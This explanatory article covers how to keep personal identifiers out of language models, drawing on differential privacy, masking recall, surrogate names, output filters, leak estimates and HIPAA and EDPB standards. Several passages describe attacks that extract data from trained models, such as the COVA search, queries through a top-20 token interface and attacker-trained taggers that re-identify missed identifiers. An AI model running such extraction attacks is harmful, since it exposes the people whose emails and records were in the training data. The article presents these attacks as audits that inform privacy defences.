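Suppose Ilse Varrow's email address occurs in only one email in her employer's archive. If the model under attack never trained on that email, the attacker would have to guess the "quillback73" in her address, with a chance of perhaps one in a million. With an ε of 1, training on the email can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million. With an ε of 8, the limit is about 3,000 in a million, or 0.3 per cent. If the address were easier to guess, with a chance of one in a thousand, the formula would give a probability above one for an ε of 8, and so would set no limit.

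The guarantee doesn't depend on a detector or on what the attacker already knows. It covers Varrow's spelled-out address and a remark about "the pilot with the burn scar" as fully as it covers an ordinary phone number.

In ordinary training, software takes a batch of examples, calculates how to change the model's weights to make each example more likely, and applies the average change. The usual private version adds two steps, clipping and noise:

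1. Choose the batch at random, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Calculate the change that each example calls for separately.
3. Clip each change. If its size exceeds a limit C, shrink it to C.
4. Add up the clipped changes, then add random noise in proportion to C.
5. Divide by the batch size and apply the result to the weights.

Every step reveals a little about the data, so the developer also keeps a running total, which gives the final ε.

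After clipping, one example can shift the sum by at most C, and the noise hides a shift of that size. A pattern that thousands of examples share shifts the sum by thousands of times as much, so the model can still learn it. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that a Google team pretrained this way. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.61 times C in any one direction, and each batch contained around 518,000 examples.

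### Repeated identifiers get less protection

The definition of a record matters as much as ε. VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If an identifier occurs in several sequences, their ε values add up and the guarantee weakens. The VaultGemma team sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate record. A person whose address is in such a document has a combined ε of up to 14, which allows the chance of a leak to grow by a factor of more than a million.

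Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, the model's announcement, that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but that if many sequences contain it, the model can generally supply it. Repetition may also be why Lukas and colleagues could still extract 3 per cent of the names from a model trained with an ε of 8.

Masking can make up for some of this weakness. If Varrow's address appears in 40 sequences, an ε of 2 for each adds up to 80, which is effectively no protection. If the detector catches 39 of those mentions, the remaining one has an ε of 2. Private training best protects identifiers that appear only once or twice, and those that survive good masking often appear no more than that.

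Sinha and McKenna recommend counting everything from one user as a single record where the data allow it. In an email archive, this would protect Varrow's own messages as a group. It would not fully protect her address if forty colleagues had also mentioned it, because their emails would count as forty other records.

### What recall adds to the guarantee

*Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2022) proves a link between recall and leakage. It compares a model trained on text containing a secret with one trained on the same text after a placeholder replaces the secret. If the two models are almost impossible to tell apart, an attacker can learn almost nothing about the secret.

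The theorem is about a secret drawn at random from some known distribution, such as all the phone numbers that customers might give. Suppose private training gives a guarantee of ε for the secrets that the detector misses. With masking as well, the guarantee for a random secret becomes

new ε = log(1 + (1 − r) × (e^ε − 1))

and δ shrinks to (1 − r) × δ.

The detector catches the secret with probability r, which makes the two training texts identical. It misses the secret with probability 1 − r, and training on it can then multiply the chance of any outcome by at most e^ε, ignoring δ. Averaged over both cases, the chance of an outcome grows by a factor of at most r + (1 − r) × e^ε, the expression inside the logarithm.

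| ε from training alone | With recall of 0.95 | With recall of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

One reason masking seems to help much less when ε is 8 is that ε is a logarithm. An ε of 8 allows the chance of a leak to grow by a factor of 2,981, and masking with a recall of 0.95 lowers that factor to 150. The largest increase allowed relative to the starting chance, e^ε − 1, falls by exactly 95 per cent in every row of the middle column.

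A version of the claim about recall holds exactly for the guaranteed limit on a model's leakage. The model may leak far less than that limit, both before and after masking, so the theorem doesn't give the ratio between actual leakage before masking and after it.

Ordinary training has no finite ε, so the increase it allows is unlimited and remains so when scaled to 5 per cent. Without private training, recall gives a much weaker guarantee. The probability that a random secret leaks is at most 1 − r higher than if the developer had certainly masked it, because a secret that the detector catches cannot leak from this text. With a recall of 0.95, this guarantee would hold even if the model revealed every secret the detector missed.

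The theorem also gives only an average over secrets. If an attacker knows that the detector misses addresses written with "at" and "dot", masking does not reduce the ε from training for Varrow's spelled-out address. Masking also reduces ε less for any group that the detector handles badly. One detector had a recall of 0.26 on official and card numbers in Telugu, and at that recall an ε of 1 falls only to 0.82.

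Two details in the paper need correcting. Zhao and colleagues report that a detector with a recall of 0.90 reduces an ε of 1 to 0.12, but their formula gives 0.16. Their Theorem 8 gives a guarantee for a group of secrets in which ε grows with the proportion that the detector "detects", which would make a better detector worse for privacy. The word should be "misses", because the proof relies on an earlier result that adds up ε over the secrets the detector leaves in. For 100 different secrets, a recall of 0.95 and an ε of 1, the corrected total is 5, not the 95 given by the printed version.

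### Adding noise only where it is needed

Most text contains no personal data, so adding noise to all of it seems wasteful. In *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2021) proposed marking the sensitive tokens with a detector and using private training only for those. The guarantee then applies to pairs of datasets that differ only in a marked token. Datasets containing "My ID is 123" and "My ID is 456" must produce nearly indistinguishable models, but datasets containing "Hello there" and "Hi there" need not.

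On Wikipedia text, with all digits treated as sensitive, a small model had a perplexity of 61 with ordinary training, 306 with standard private training and 160 with the selective method. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better. Both private versions had an ε of about 4.9. The selective method's advantage over standard private training was much smaller on simulated customer service conversations, where 18.3 per cent of the tokens were sensitive, compared with 2.8 per cent in the Wikipedia text.

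The selective method fails on the same identifiers that masking misses, because the model trains without noise on any token the detector doesn't mark. Shi and colleagues tested this by planting the sentence "My ID is 341752" ten times and making the detector miss the number. Once they had trained long enough to predict text well, both the selective model and a model trained on masked text ranked that number well above others. At intermediate stages, the selective method exposed the number less than masking did. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that privacy may not hold for anything the detector fails to mark.

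Zhao and colleagues go further, arguing that a developer with a perfect detector could mask everything it found and have an ε of zero. With an imperfect detector, the ε of the selective method is infinite for the secrets the detector misses. The best argument for the method is therefore that, unlike masking, it lets a model learn the general form of sensitive data, such as how people write dates and order numbers.

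*Context-Aware Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (2023) describes a variant that looks for whole sequences in which someone may reveal a secret. This could catch a password that has no recognisable form, but the privacy guarantee still covers only the sequences the detector flags.

Zhao and colleagues' method, confidentially redacted training, adds a second, much broader screen. The developer first removes repeated sentences and masks whatever the ordinary detector finds. The broad screen then flags any sentence that might still contain a secret. The developer trains the model with noise on the flagged sentences and on every sentence containing a placeholder, and without noise on the rest.

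The broad screen can tolerate many false alarms because they only add some noise, whereas masking the same words would remove them. In the experiments, the ordinary detector and the broad screen used the same tagger at different settings. The broad screen flagged every word the tagger labelled as a name, number or similar item, and any other word to which the tagger gave less than a 90 per cent probability of being ordinary. On 200 hand-labelled examples, the ordinary detector found 90 per cent of the secrets and the broad screen found all of them.

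But 200 examples are too few for a guarantee. If each contained one secret, finding them all would rule out only miss rates above about 1.5 per cent. The theorem adds the broad screen's miss rate to δ, which was 0.00008 in the experiments. If the screen misses 1 per cent of secrets, δ becomes more than a hundred times as large. A developer without a nearly perfect screen can avoid this problem by applying noisy training to all the text.

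To test confidentially redacted training, Zhao and colleagues planted ten invented six-digit ID numbers, twenty times each, in two sets of conversations. They varied the detector's miss rate from 0 to 0.5 and measured exposure, or how highly each model ranked the planted numbers among all possible ones. With ordinary training on masked text, exposure was low when the detector missed nothing and rose sharply as it missed more. Selective differential privacy did about as badly. With confidentially redacted training, exposure stayed close to zero at every miss rate.

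This is one of the few experiments that vary recall directly, but it measured ranking and did not test whether anyone could extract the numbers. It also doesn't show how much of the protection came from the noise. The planted sentences were identical, so removing repeated sentences should have reduced twenty copies to one before training, a step the other methods apparently lacked. A fairer comparison would remove repeats for every method.

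The method had little effect on how well a small version of GPT-2 predicted the conversations. But customer service conversations are an easier test than text full of rare facts, because they are repetitive and a model can learn them from patterns that many examples share.

### What private training costs

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open language model pretrained entirely with differential privacy, although it is very small by current standards. Google trained it on 2,048 of its specialised chips. Based on the batch size and number of steps, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four times its dataset. Private training needs very large batches so that the shared patterns outweigh the noise, and calculating each example's change to the model separately takes extra memory and time.

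In return, the model showed no memorisation in the usual completion test. On about a million training passages, it never reproduced the next fifty tokens, even approximately, while the other Gemma models all reproduced some. This is strong evidence that the model didn't memorise long passages, but the team didn't test short identifiers or measure how the result depends on the number of attempts. They had also filtered out some personal information before training.

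The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary model of the same size and with GPT-2 XL, a somewhat larger model from 2019. The first two rows come from the VaultGemma team. The others come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), which had each model write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check the claims against Wikipedia.

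| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 11% | 40% | 6% |
| Easy science questions answered correctly | 52% | 71% | 51% |
| Correct claims in science articles | 40% | 50% | 39% |
| Correct claims in articles about AI | 43% | 52% | 28% |

The result for science articles is the most informative. The Wikipedia articles date from after 2020, so VaultGemma had probably trained on them and GPT-2 XL could not have, yet the two models were about equally accurate.

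Ramesh and colleagues then tested how often a model must see a fact to learn it. They invented facts such as the capitals of fictional places and fine-tuned GPT-2 on them for fifteen passes. With ordinary training, the model learned facts that occurred once in each pass. With differentially private training at an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them, even those that occurred sixty times in each pass, or 900 times in all.

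This is better protection for missed identifiers than the guarantee promises. Nine hundred repetitions would make the formal limit meaningless, but in this test the noise still kept the model from learning the repeated text. The drawback is that private training can't distinguish a patient's phone number from a rare drug side effect, so if each occurs only a handful of times, the model learns neither.

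Varrow's employer could start with an ordinary pretrained model and use private training only when fine-tuning it on the company's emails. This takes far less computing power than private pretraining, and *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presented a workflow for it based on the software behind VaultGemma. However, private fine-tuning protects only the emails and doesn't erase personal data that the model memorised in pretraining.

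The employer might also gain little from the emails. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on new articles about AI, ordinary training raised the share of correct claims on those topics from 32.9 to 37.7 per cent. With an ε of 8, the share was 31.6 per cent, no better than before fine-tuning, but the noise did not measurably damage what the model already knew.

### Hiding missed identifiers among false ones

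Replacing the identifiers a detector finds with invented ones takes far fewer resources, and it helps hide the ones the detector misses. If a masked email contains thirty placeholders and the name "Ilse Varrow", anyone can see that the detector missed her name. If invented names replace the placeholders, a reader can't easily tell which name is real. Researchers who work with medical records call this "hiding in plain sight".

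In *Hiding in plain sight*, Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2012) had three readers look for the real identifiers left in 81 clinical notes after software had replaced those it found. In notes with average or high amounts of personal data, the readers failed to recognise about 90 per cent of the identifiers the software had missed. If that held generally, a detector with a recall of 0.94 would leave only 0.6 per cent of identifiers both unmasked and recognisable.

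Later attacks were more successful. In one test, four readers searched 200 documents and found 27 per cent of the missed identifiers, though most of the items they picked were false. Another test simulated an attacker who had 800 clinical notes and knew how the hospital had processed them. The attacker marked everything that looked like an identifier in half of the notes, whether real or invented, and trained a tagger on the result. This tagger tended to miss the same kinds of identifier as the hospital's own. The attacker could therefore run it on the other half and treat any identifiers it missed as real.

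The attacker identified 211 of the 310 missed identifiers (68 per cent) but also mistook 191 invented ones for real, so only about half of the guesses were right. The table applies these rates to a detector with a recall of 0.95.

| Who looked for missed identifiers | Share of them found | Share of all identifiers exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, if the text has placeholders | 100% | 5% |
| Three readers, 81 notes | about 10% | 0.5% |
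| Four readers, 200 documents | 27% | 1.3% |
| Attacker with a trained tagger, 800 notes | 68% | 3.4% |

Protection also depends on how the developer chooses the invented values. Most software gives each person one false name throughout a document, which keeps the text readable. Suppose a note mentions Ilse Varrow six times and the detector misses one mention. The note then contains "Mara Holt" five times and "Ilse Varrow" once, and an attacker who knows the method can tell that the name appearing once is real.

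Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, suggest varying the false name. After each mention, their software keeps the current false name half the time and picks a new one otherwise. The note might then contain Holt twice, Quist twice, Brand once and Varrow once. They count a document as leaking only if the real name occurs more often than every false one. In simulations where the detector missed one identifier in a thousand, the share of leaking documents fell from 27.1 per cent with a single false name to 0.1 per cent with varied ones. At a higher miss rate, the share with varied names was still 57.7 per cent, down from 94.2.

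The simulations distributed the misses at random, which makes the method look better than it is. If the tagger missed all six mentions of Varrow, no false name would appear as often as the real one. The measure also does not account for an attacker who trains a tagger to imitate the original detector.

All these attackers had the text. Invented values should also help against someone who has only the trained model. Suppose the detector catches 39 of the 40 mentions of Varrow's email address, and the model reproduces each address in proportion to how often it occurred. If her employer replaced the 39 mentions with a single false address, an attacker who typed "harbour pilot, Skerrow" many times would see the false address almost always and the real one about once in forty attempts, and could infer that the rare one was real. If the employer used 39 different false addresses, the attacker would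 have forty equally common candidates, but could write to all of them. Invented values make the real address harder to pick out, but they don't stop the model from memorising it.

Placeholders can also be a weakness in trained systems. *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* examines word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words based on the words that appear near them. If a developer trains embeddings on text in which placeholders have replaced the names, any name that still has an embedding must be one the detector missed.

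Developers can use a detector with high recall and replace the identifiers it finds with invented values. *Decoding the hallmarks of GLP-1RA weight-loss super-responders*, a study of patients on weight-loss drugs, used health records in which software had found an estimated 99 per cent or more of the identifiers and replaced them with plausible false ones. This combination is probably the best protection available for text that people will read, but it is not guaranteed to work.

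### Blocking personal data after training

A developer can also run a detector over the model's output, without changing the model, and block any identifiers it finds before the user sees them. This takes little compute and can stop leaks of data that the model learned in pretraining. The detector should differ from the one used for masking, which would probably miss the same identifiers again. An output filter doesn't protect a model whose weights the developer has released, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter.

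Another approach changes the model's internal activity. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates this activity into thousands of features, and look for features that are active when the model is about to write personal data. They then suppress those features while the model runs. In principle, this could protect identifiers that the detector missed, because it targets a type of data and doesn't need a list of identifiers. Researchers usually judge success by whether the correct identifier becomes less probable.

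Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, showed that this test is too easy to pass. They fine-tuned three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on invented clinical notes that ended with a name, a patient number, a phone number and an email address. In each model, they suppressed the most promising feature for each of these four types at three depths, which gave 36 cases, and compared each result with the effect of a random change of the same size.

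Of the 36 cases, 17 passed the usual test. Only one of those also passed a stricter test, which required the correct identifier to fall in the model's ranking and the chosen feature to have at least five times the effect of a random change. In some cases, random changes lowered the probability more than suppressing the chosen feature did.

The usual threshold would not stop a patient attacker either. It corresponds to a drop of about a quarter in the average probability of each token. For a six-token email address, that makes the whole address about a sixth as likely, so an attacker would need roughly six times as many attempts.

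Suppression can also damage the model. In the one case that passed the stricter test, accuracy on medical and general knowledge questions changed by at most one percentage point. In two of the cases that failed it, accuracy fell by 12 to 34 points, which suggests that suppression disrupted the model generally, not just its memory of personal data.

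## How much recall is enough, and what does more of it cost?

A developer needs higher recall when the text contains more personal data and when the model repeats missed identifiers more readily. The same recall can therefore be enough for a small set of medical conversations but far too low for a web corpus. Higher recall usually means masking more harmless text, which makes the trained model less useful. Neither the main American health privacy rules nor European guidance on anonymous data specifies a minimum recall.

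### Estimating the number of leaks

A developer can roughly estimate how many identifiers an attack would extract after masking:

expected leaks = N × (1 − r) × q

N is the number of identifiers in the original text, r is the detector's recall, and q is the extraction rate for the identifiers it misses.

Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune a model on conversations with 1,000 patients, each of whom gives one email address. In Furukawa and Oprea's medical conversations, fine-tuning raised the success rate on email addresses by 11.8 percentage points for an attacker with the masked record and fifty guesses. The second example is a web corpus, the Pile. Subramani and colleagues estimate that it contains 12.6 million email addresses, of which their largest model could complete about a fifth. The table uses these two rates for q.

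| Recall | Hospital: addresses missed | Hospital: expected leaks | Web corpus: addresses missed | Web corpus: expected leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 6 | 630,000 | 126,000 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 1 | 126,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.9996 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

With a recall of 0.9996, the hospital's model has about a 95 per cent chance of leaking no addresses, but the web model would still leak about 1,000. To expect only one leak, the web developer would need a detector that misses no more than five of the 12.6 million addresses.

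The hospital couldn't confirm recall this high by sampling. To rule out a miss rate above 0.04 per cent, it would have to check about 7,500 mentions and find no misses, and its conversations contain fewer mentions than that. But people could read every conversation and mask whatever the detector missed, which would be impossible for the Pile.

The number of leaks also does not measure how much harm each one does. Many addresses in a web corpus are already public, whereas an address from the hospital's model could reveal that someone was ill. A hospital might therefore reject a recall of 0.95 because of leaks affecting six patients.

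These estimates are rough. Both values of q come from models trained on unmasked text, and the attackers had different information and different numbers of guesses. The rate for the Pile also includes lucky guesses.

Using recall per mention can underestimate the number of leaks. People in Furukawa and Oprea's medical data appear in an average of 2.69 conversations. If a person's address occurred in all of their conversations and the detector missed 5 per cent of mentions independently, about 13 per cent of addresses would remain unmasked in at least one conversation. The hospital should then expect about 15 leaks instead of six.

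The choice of model also affects how much leaks. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, then attacked each one using a summary of each patient's symptoms and allowing five guesses. Fine-tuning raised the success rate for email addresses by 4.8 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.8 points in the 14-billion-parameter model, but made almost no difference in the 3-billion-parameter model. A hospital that moved from the 7-billion to the 14-billion model could nearly triple its expected leaks, even with the same detector.

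### Choosing a detector's threshold

A tagger usually gives each possible identifier a score, and the developer masks everything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also masks more ordinary words. If the scores are accurate probabilities, it makes sense to mask an item when

p × q × H > C

Here p is the probability that the item is an identifier, q is the probability that an attack would extract it if it stayed in the text, H is the harm of one leak, and C is the harm of losing one item of text. The threshold for p is therefore C ÷ (q × H).

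Suppose the hospital considers a leak 1,000 times as bad as losing one item. At the rates for fifty guesses, it should mask any possible email address with at least a 0.8 per cent chance of being real. Birth dates were much harder to extract, with a gain of only 2.6 points, so their threshold would be about 4 per cent. A single threshold for every type would mask too many dates or too few email addresses.

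In practice a tagger's scores are often poor estimates of probability, so testing different thresholds on text that people have labelled is safer. Suppose a lower threshold finds ten more email addresses but also masks 2,000 ordinary words. At a q of 11.8 per cent, masking those ten addresses prevents about 1.2 leaks, or one leak for about every 1,700 ordinary words masked. A hospital willing to mask at most 1,000 ordinary words to prevent a leak would keep the higher threshold, while one willing to mask 10,000 would choose the lower.

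No experiment can determine the right value for H, but stating the value used at least shows the developer's judgement, which choosing 0.95 or 0.99 alone does not.

### What too much masking costs

High recall can remove information a model needs. Presidio found every date in Furukawa and Oprea's conversations, but its precision was only 0.13, so it masked nearly seven other items for each real date. Where these were medication quantities, a dose such as 40 mg could be masked as a date, and a model can't learn the right dose from the masked text.

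A better detector could avoid most of this damage without lowering recall. For instance, the developer could add a rule that a number followed by "mg" is not a date. Lowering the threshold is often the most wasteful way to raise recall.

To measure how masking affected usefulness, Furukawa and Oprea asked their models to do tasks that require personal data, such as drafting an email to a doctor with the patient's phone number and birth date. The models trained on the original text never left a placeholder in an answer. Those trained on masked text gave answers without placeholders in only 64.3 per cent of the medical turns and 84.8 per cent of the legal ones. The test checked only for placeholders, so even these answers may have been wrong.

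Standard measures barely reflected the problem. Masking raised perplexity only from 2.37 to 2.47 on the medical conversations and from 2.25 to 2.37 on the legal ones.

Better precision would not fully solve this, because even correct masking teaches a model to write placeholders. Higher recall could make it write them more often. Replacing identifiers with invented values should help, because the training answers would still look complete, but Furukawa and Oprea tested only placeholders.

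The loss was larger on the court judgments that Lukas and colleagues used. GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 9 after training on the original text and 16 after training on the masked text. When they masked the identifiers in the first model's output, its perplexity was 14, so most of the loss seems to come from hiding identifiers, whether before or after training.

### The two American routes

Under American health privacy law, a hospital can't trade privacy for usefulness as freely as it could under the threshold formula. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lifts its usual restrictions on health information once the hospital has de-identified it. In its guidance, HHS, the US health department, describes two ways to de-identify data and says that the data's usefulness does not determine whether the hospital has met the standard.

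Under the Safe Harbor route, the hospital must remove 18 types of identifier relating to patients and to their relatives, employers and household members. These include names, phone numbers, email addresses, most places smaller than a state, and all parts of a date except the year. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains.

The rule sets no permitted miss rate. Read literally, it requires a recall of 1.00 on the listed types, so one surviving phone number is a failure. Presidio's recall of 0.62 on places would fall far short. Even perfect recall on those types could leave a patient identifiable. If Ilse Varrow's medical notes included her job as a harbour pilot, the hospital would have to remove her name and town. Her job is not a listed type, so the hospital would have to remove it only if it counted as a "unique identifying"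 characteristic, the last item on the list, or if the hospital knew that it could identify her.

The other route, Expert Determination, requires a qualified expert to find that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small", taking into account other information the recipient could reasonably obtain. The expert must also document the methods and results. HHS states that "no explicit numerical level" of risk meets the standard in every case. A recall below 1.00 can therefore be acceptable if the missed identifiers are hard to use to identify a patient.

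The harm from one missed identifier depends on what else the text contains. HHS cites estimates that the combination of birth year, sex and first three postcode digits is unique for about 0.04 per cent of Americans. With a full birth date and a five-digit postcode instead, the figure is over 50 per cent. An expert would therefore worry more about a missed birth date in notes that also gave a full postcode than in notes that gave only a state.

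Both routes apply to the text, and neither requires the hospital to attack a model it trains on the result. Some experts limit how long their findings remain valid because new technology and newly available data can raise the risk.

### The European tests

European regulators also examine the trained model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law. Its Opinion 28/2024 advises them to treat a model as anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for any person in the training text: that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain it by querying the model, even by accident. The assessment should consider all the means that an attacker is reasonably likely to use (EDPB, 2024).

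A better detector reduces the number of people at risk, but not necessarily the risk for each person it misses. With a recall of 0.95 and a q of 11.8 per cent, the chance of a leak is 0.6 per cent for a randomly chosen patient but 11.8 per cent for a patient whose address the detector missed. The second figure seems to be the relevant one because of the words "any person", although the EDPB doesn't discuss this case. A developer would then need to lower q as well, for example with private training or by restricting who can use the model.

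The EDPB lists data filtering and differential privacy among the measures authorities should consider, but using or omitting any one of them is not decisive. It also accepts that authorities may require less resistance to attacks for a model that only employees can use than for one that anyone can download.

In July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which cover datasets of every kind and treat prompting an AI model as one way to extract information about people from data. The public consultation was to run until 30 October 2026, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy (2026). The final version is meant to replace a 2014 opinion, according to the law firm Sidley in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

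Under the draft, high average recall is a weak argument for anonymity because a dataset counts as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. A method of identifying people can succeed even if it works on only one person. As a simple example of data that is not anonymous, the EDPB gives a dataset that includes someone's name, email address or phone number. A single missed email address could therefore be enough to keep the masked text under the GDPR.

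The EDPB would not count an attack as successful if someone inferred every employee's salary from a dataset but was right about only one and couldn't tell which. By the same reasoning, an attacker with fifty possible addresses for a patient may not have identified anything yet. But addresses are easier to check than salaries, since the attacker could write to all fifty.

The answer can also differ between organisations. Following a 2025 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, the draft treats data as anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone, even if the original owner still can. Varrow's colleagues might recognise her in a masked email that wouldn't identify her to a contractor abroad. But if the contractor is likely to pass the email on to someone who could identify her, the data is personal for the contractor too.

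| Standard | What it examines | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Safe Harbor | The text | No listed identifiers and no known way to identify a patient |
| HIPAA Expert Determination | The risk from the text | A "very small" risk of identification |
| EDPB opinion on AI models | The risk from the trained model | An "insignificant" likelihood for any person |
| EDPB draft on anonymisation | The risk from a dataset, which can include a model | An insignificant likelihood for every person |

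A model that fails the European tests falls under the GDPR, so its developer needs a legal basis for using the personal data and must respect people's rights over it, but the failure alone does not make the model illegal. For most web corpora, this outcome is more realistic than passing the tests. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft, suggest that developers could filter scraped text by its form or replace real data with synthetic data. Both methods reduce the amount of personal data, but the draft's summary does not specify a minimum recall. Using regular expressions to remove email addresses while leaving every name would fit the suggestion but would not make a model anonymous.

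### Evidence a developer could offer

No recall figure is enough by itself, so a developer has to show what the detector misses and what an attacker can do with the missed data. The most basic evidence is recall for each type of identifier, measured on a labelled sample of the developer's own text. The developer should also report how many mentions the sample contains and break the results down by language and kind of document.

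The hospital can then estimate q by planting identifiers. Suppose its detector finds all of 300 labelled email addresses, which rules out miss rates above about 1 per cent. The hospital also plants 300 invented addresses after masking, trains the model, and makes fifty guesses at each. If it extracts none, it can rule out a q above about 1 per cent. With 1,000 patients, the expected number of leaks is then at most 0.1. For the 12.6 million addresses in the Pile, the same limits would allow up to 1,260.

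Each limit has a confidence level of 95 per cent, so the developer can be at least 90 per cent confident that both hold. The calculation also assumes that the planted addresses are as easy to extract as the real ones the detector misses. At Furukawa and Oprea's rate, the attack would extract about 35 of the 300 planted addresses, and the hospital would know that it had to improve its detector or make the model leak less.

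The search method can change the result as much as the number of guesses can. Furukawa and Oprea developed a method called COVA, which tracks hundreds of partial answers instead of settling early on the most likely start. For example, a model may assign "12/1" a higher probability than "12/3" as the start of a birthday, but assign "12/31" a higher probability than "12/11" as the full date. With only a patient's name and fifty guesses, ordinary random sampling found 4 per cent of the email addresses in the medical data, and COVA found 16 per cent.

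The model found 8 per cent of the addresses before fine-tuning, so half of COVA's successes were probably guesses. An audit should therefore include a baseline. To work out whether an inference depends on someone's data, the EDPB's draft similarly proposes repeating the inference on a version of the model made without that person's records.

Auditors should also give themselves the access that real attackers would have. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, and attacked it through an interface that showed only the twenty most likely tokens at each step. With a name and fifty guesses, they recovered 13.2 per cent of the email addresses, compared with 5.5 per cent before fine-tuning. Hiding the weights therefore didn't prevent leakage, though an interface that showed no probabilities would have blocked this attack.

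A clean result is evidence that the model resists only the attacks the developer tried, as the EDPB points out in its opinion on AI models. The EDPB advises authorities to look for records of who tested the model, when, how, how thoroughly and with what results. For an extraction audit, a useful record would include the prompts, the search method, the number of guesses per target, the number of targets and the baseline.

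The EDPB also wants documentation of the protective measures for each source of training data, including those already taken by outside suppliers. Developers who reuse public datasets because the publisher has already masked them would need to find out what was masked and how. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make attacks faster and cheaper, so a developer who relies on a clean audit should repeat it periodically, even if the model hasn't changed.
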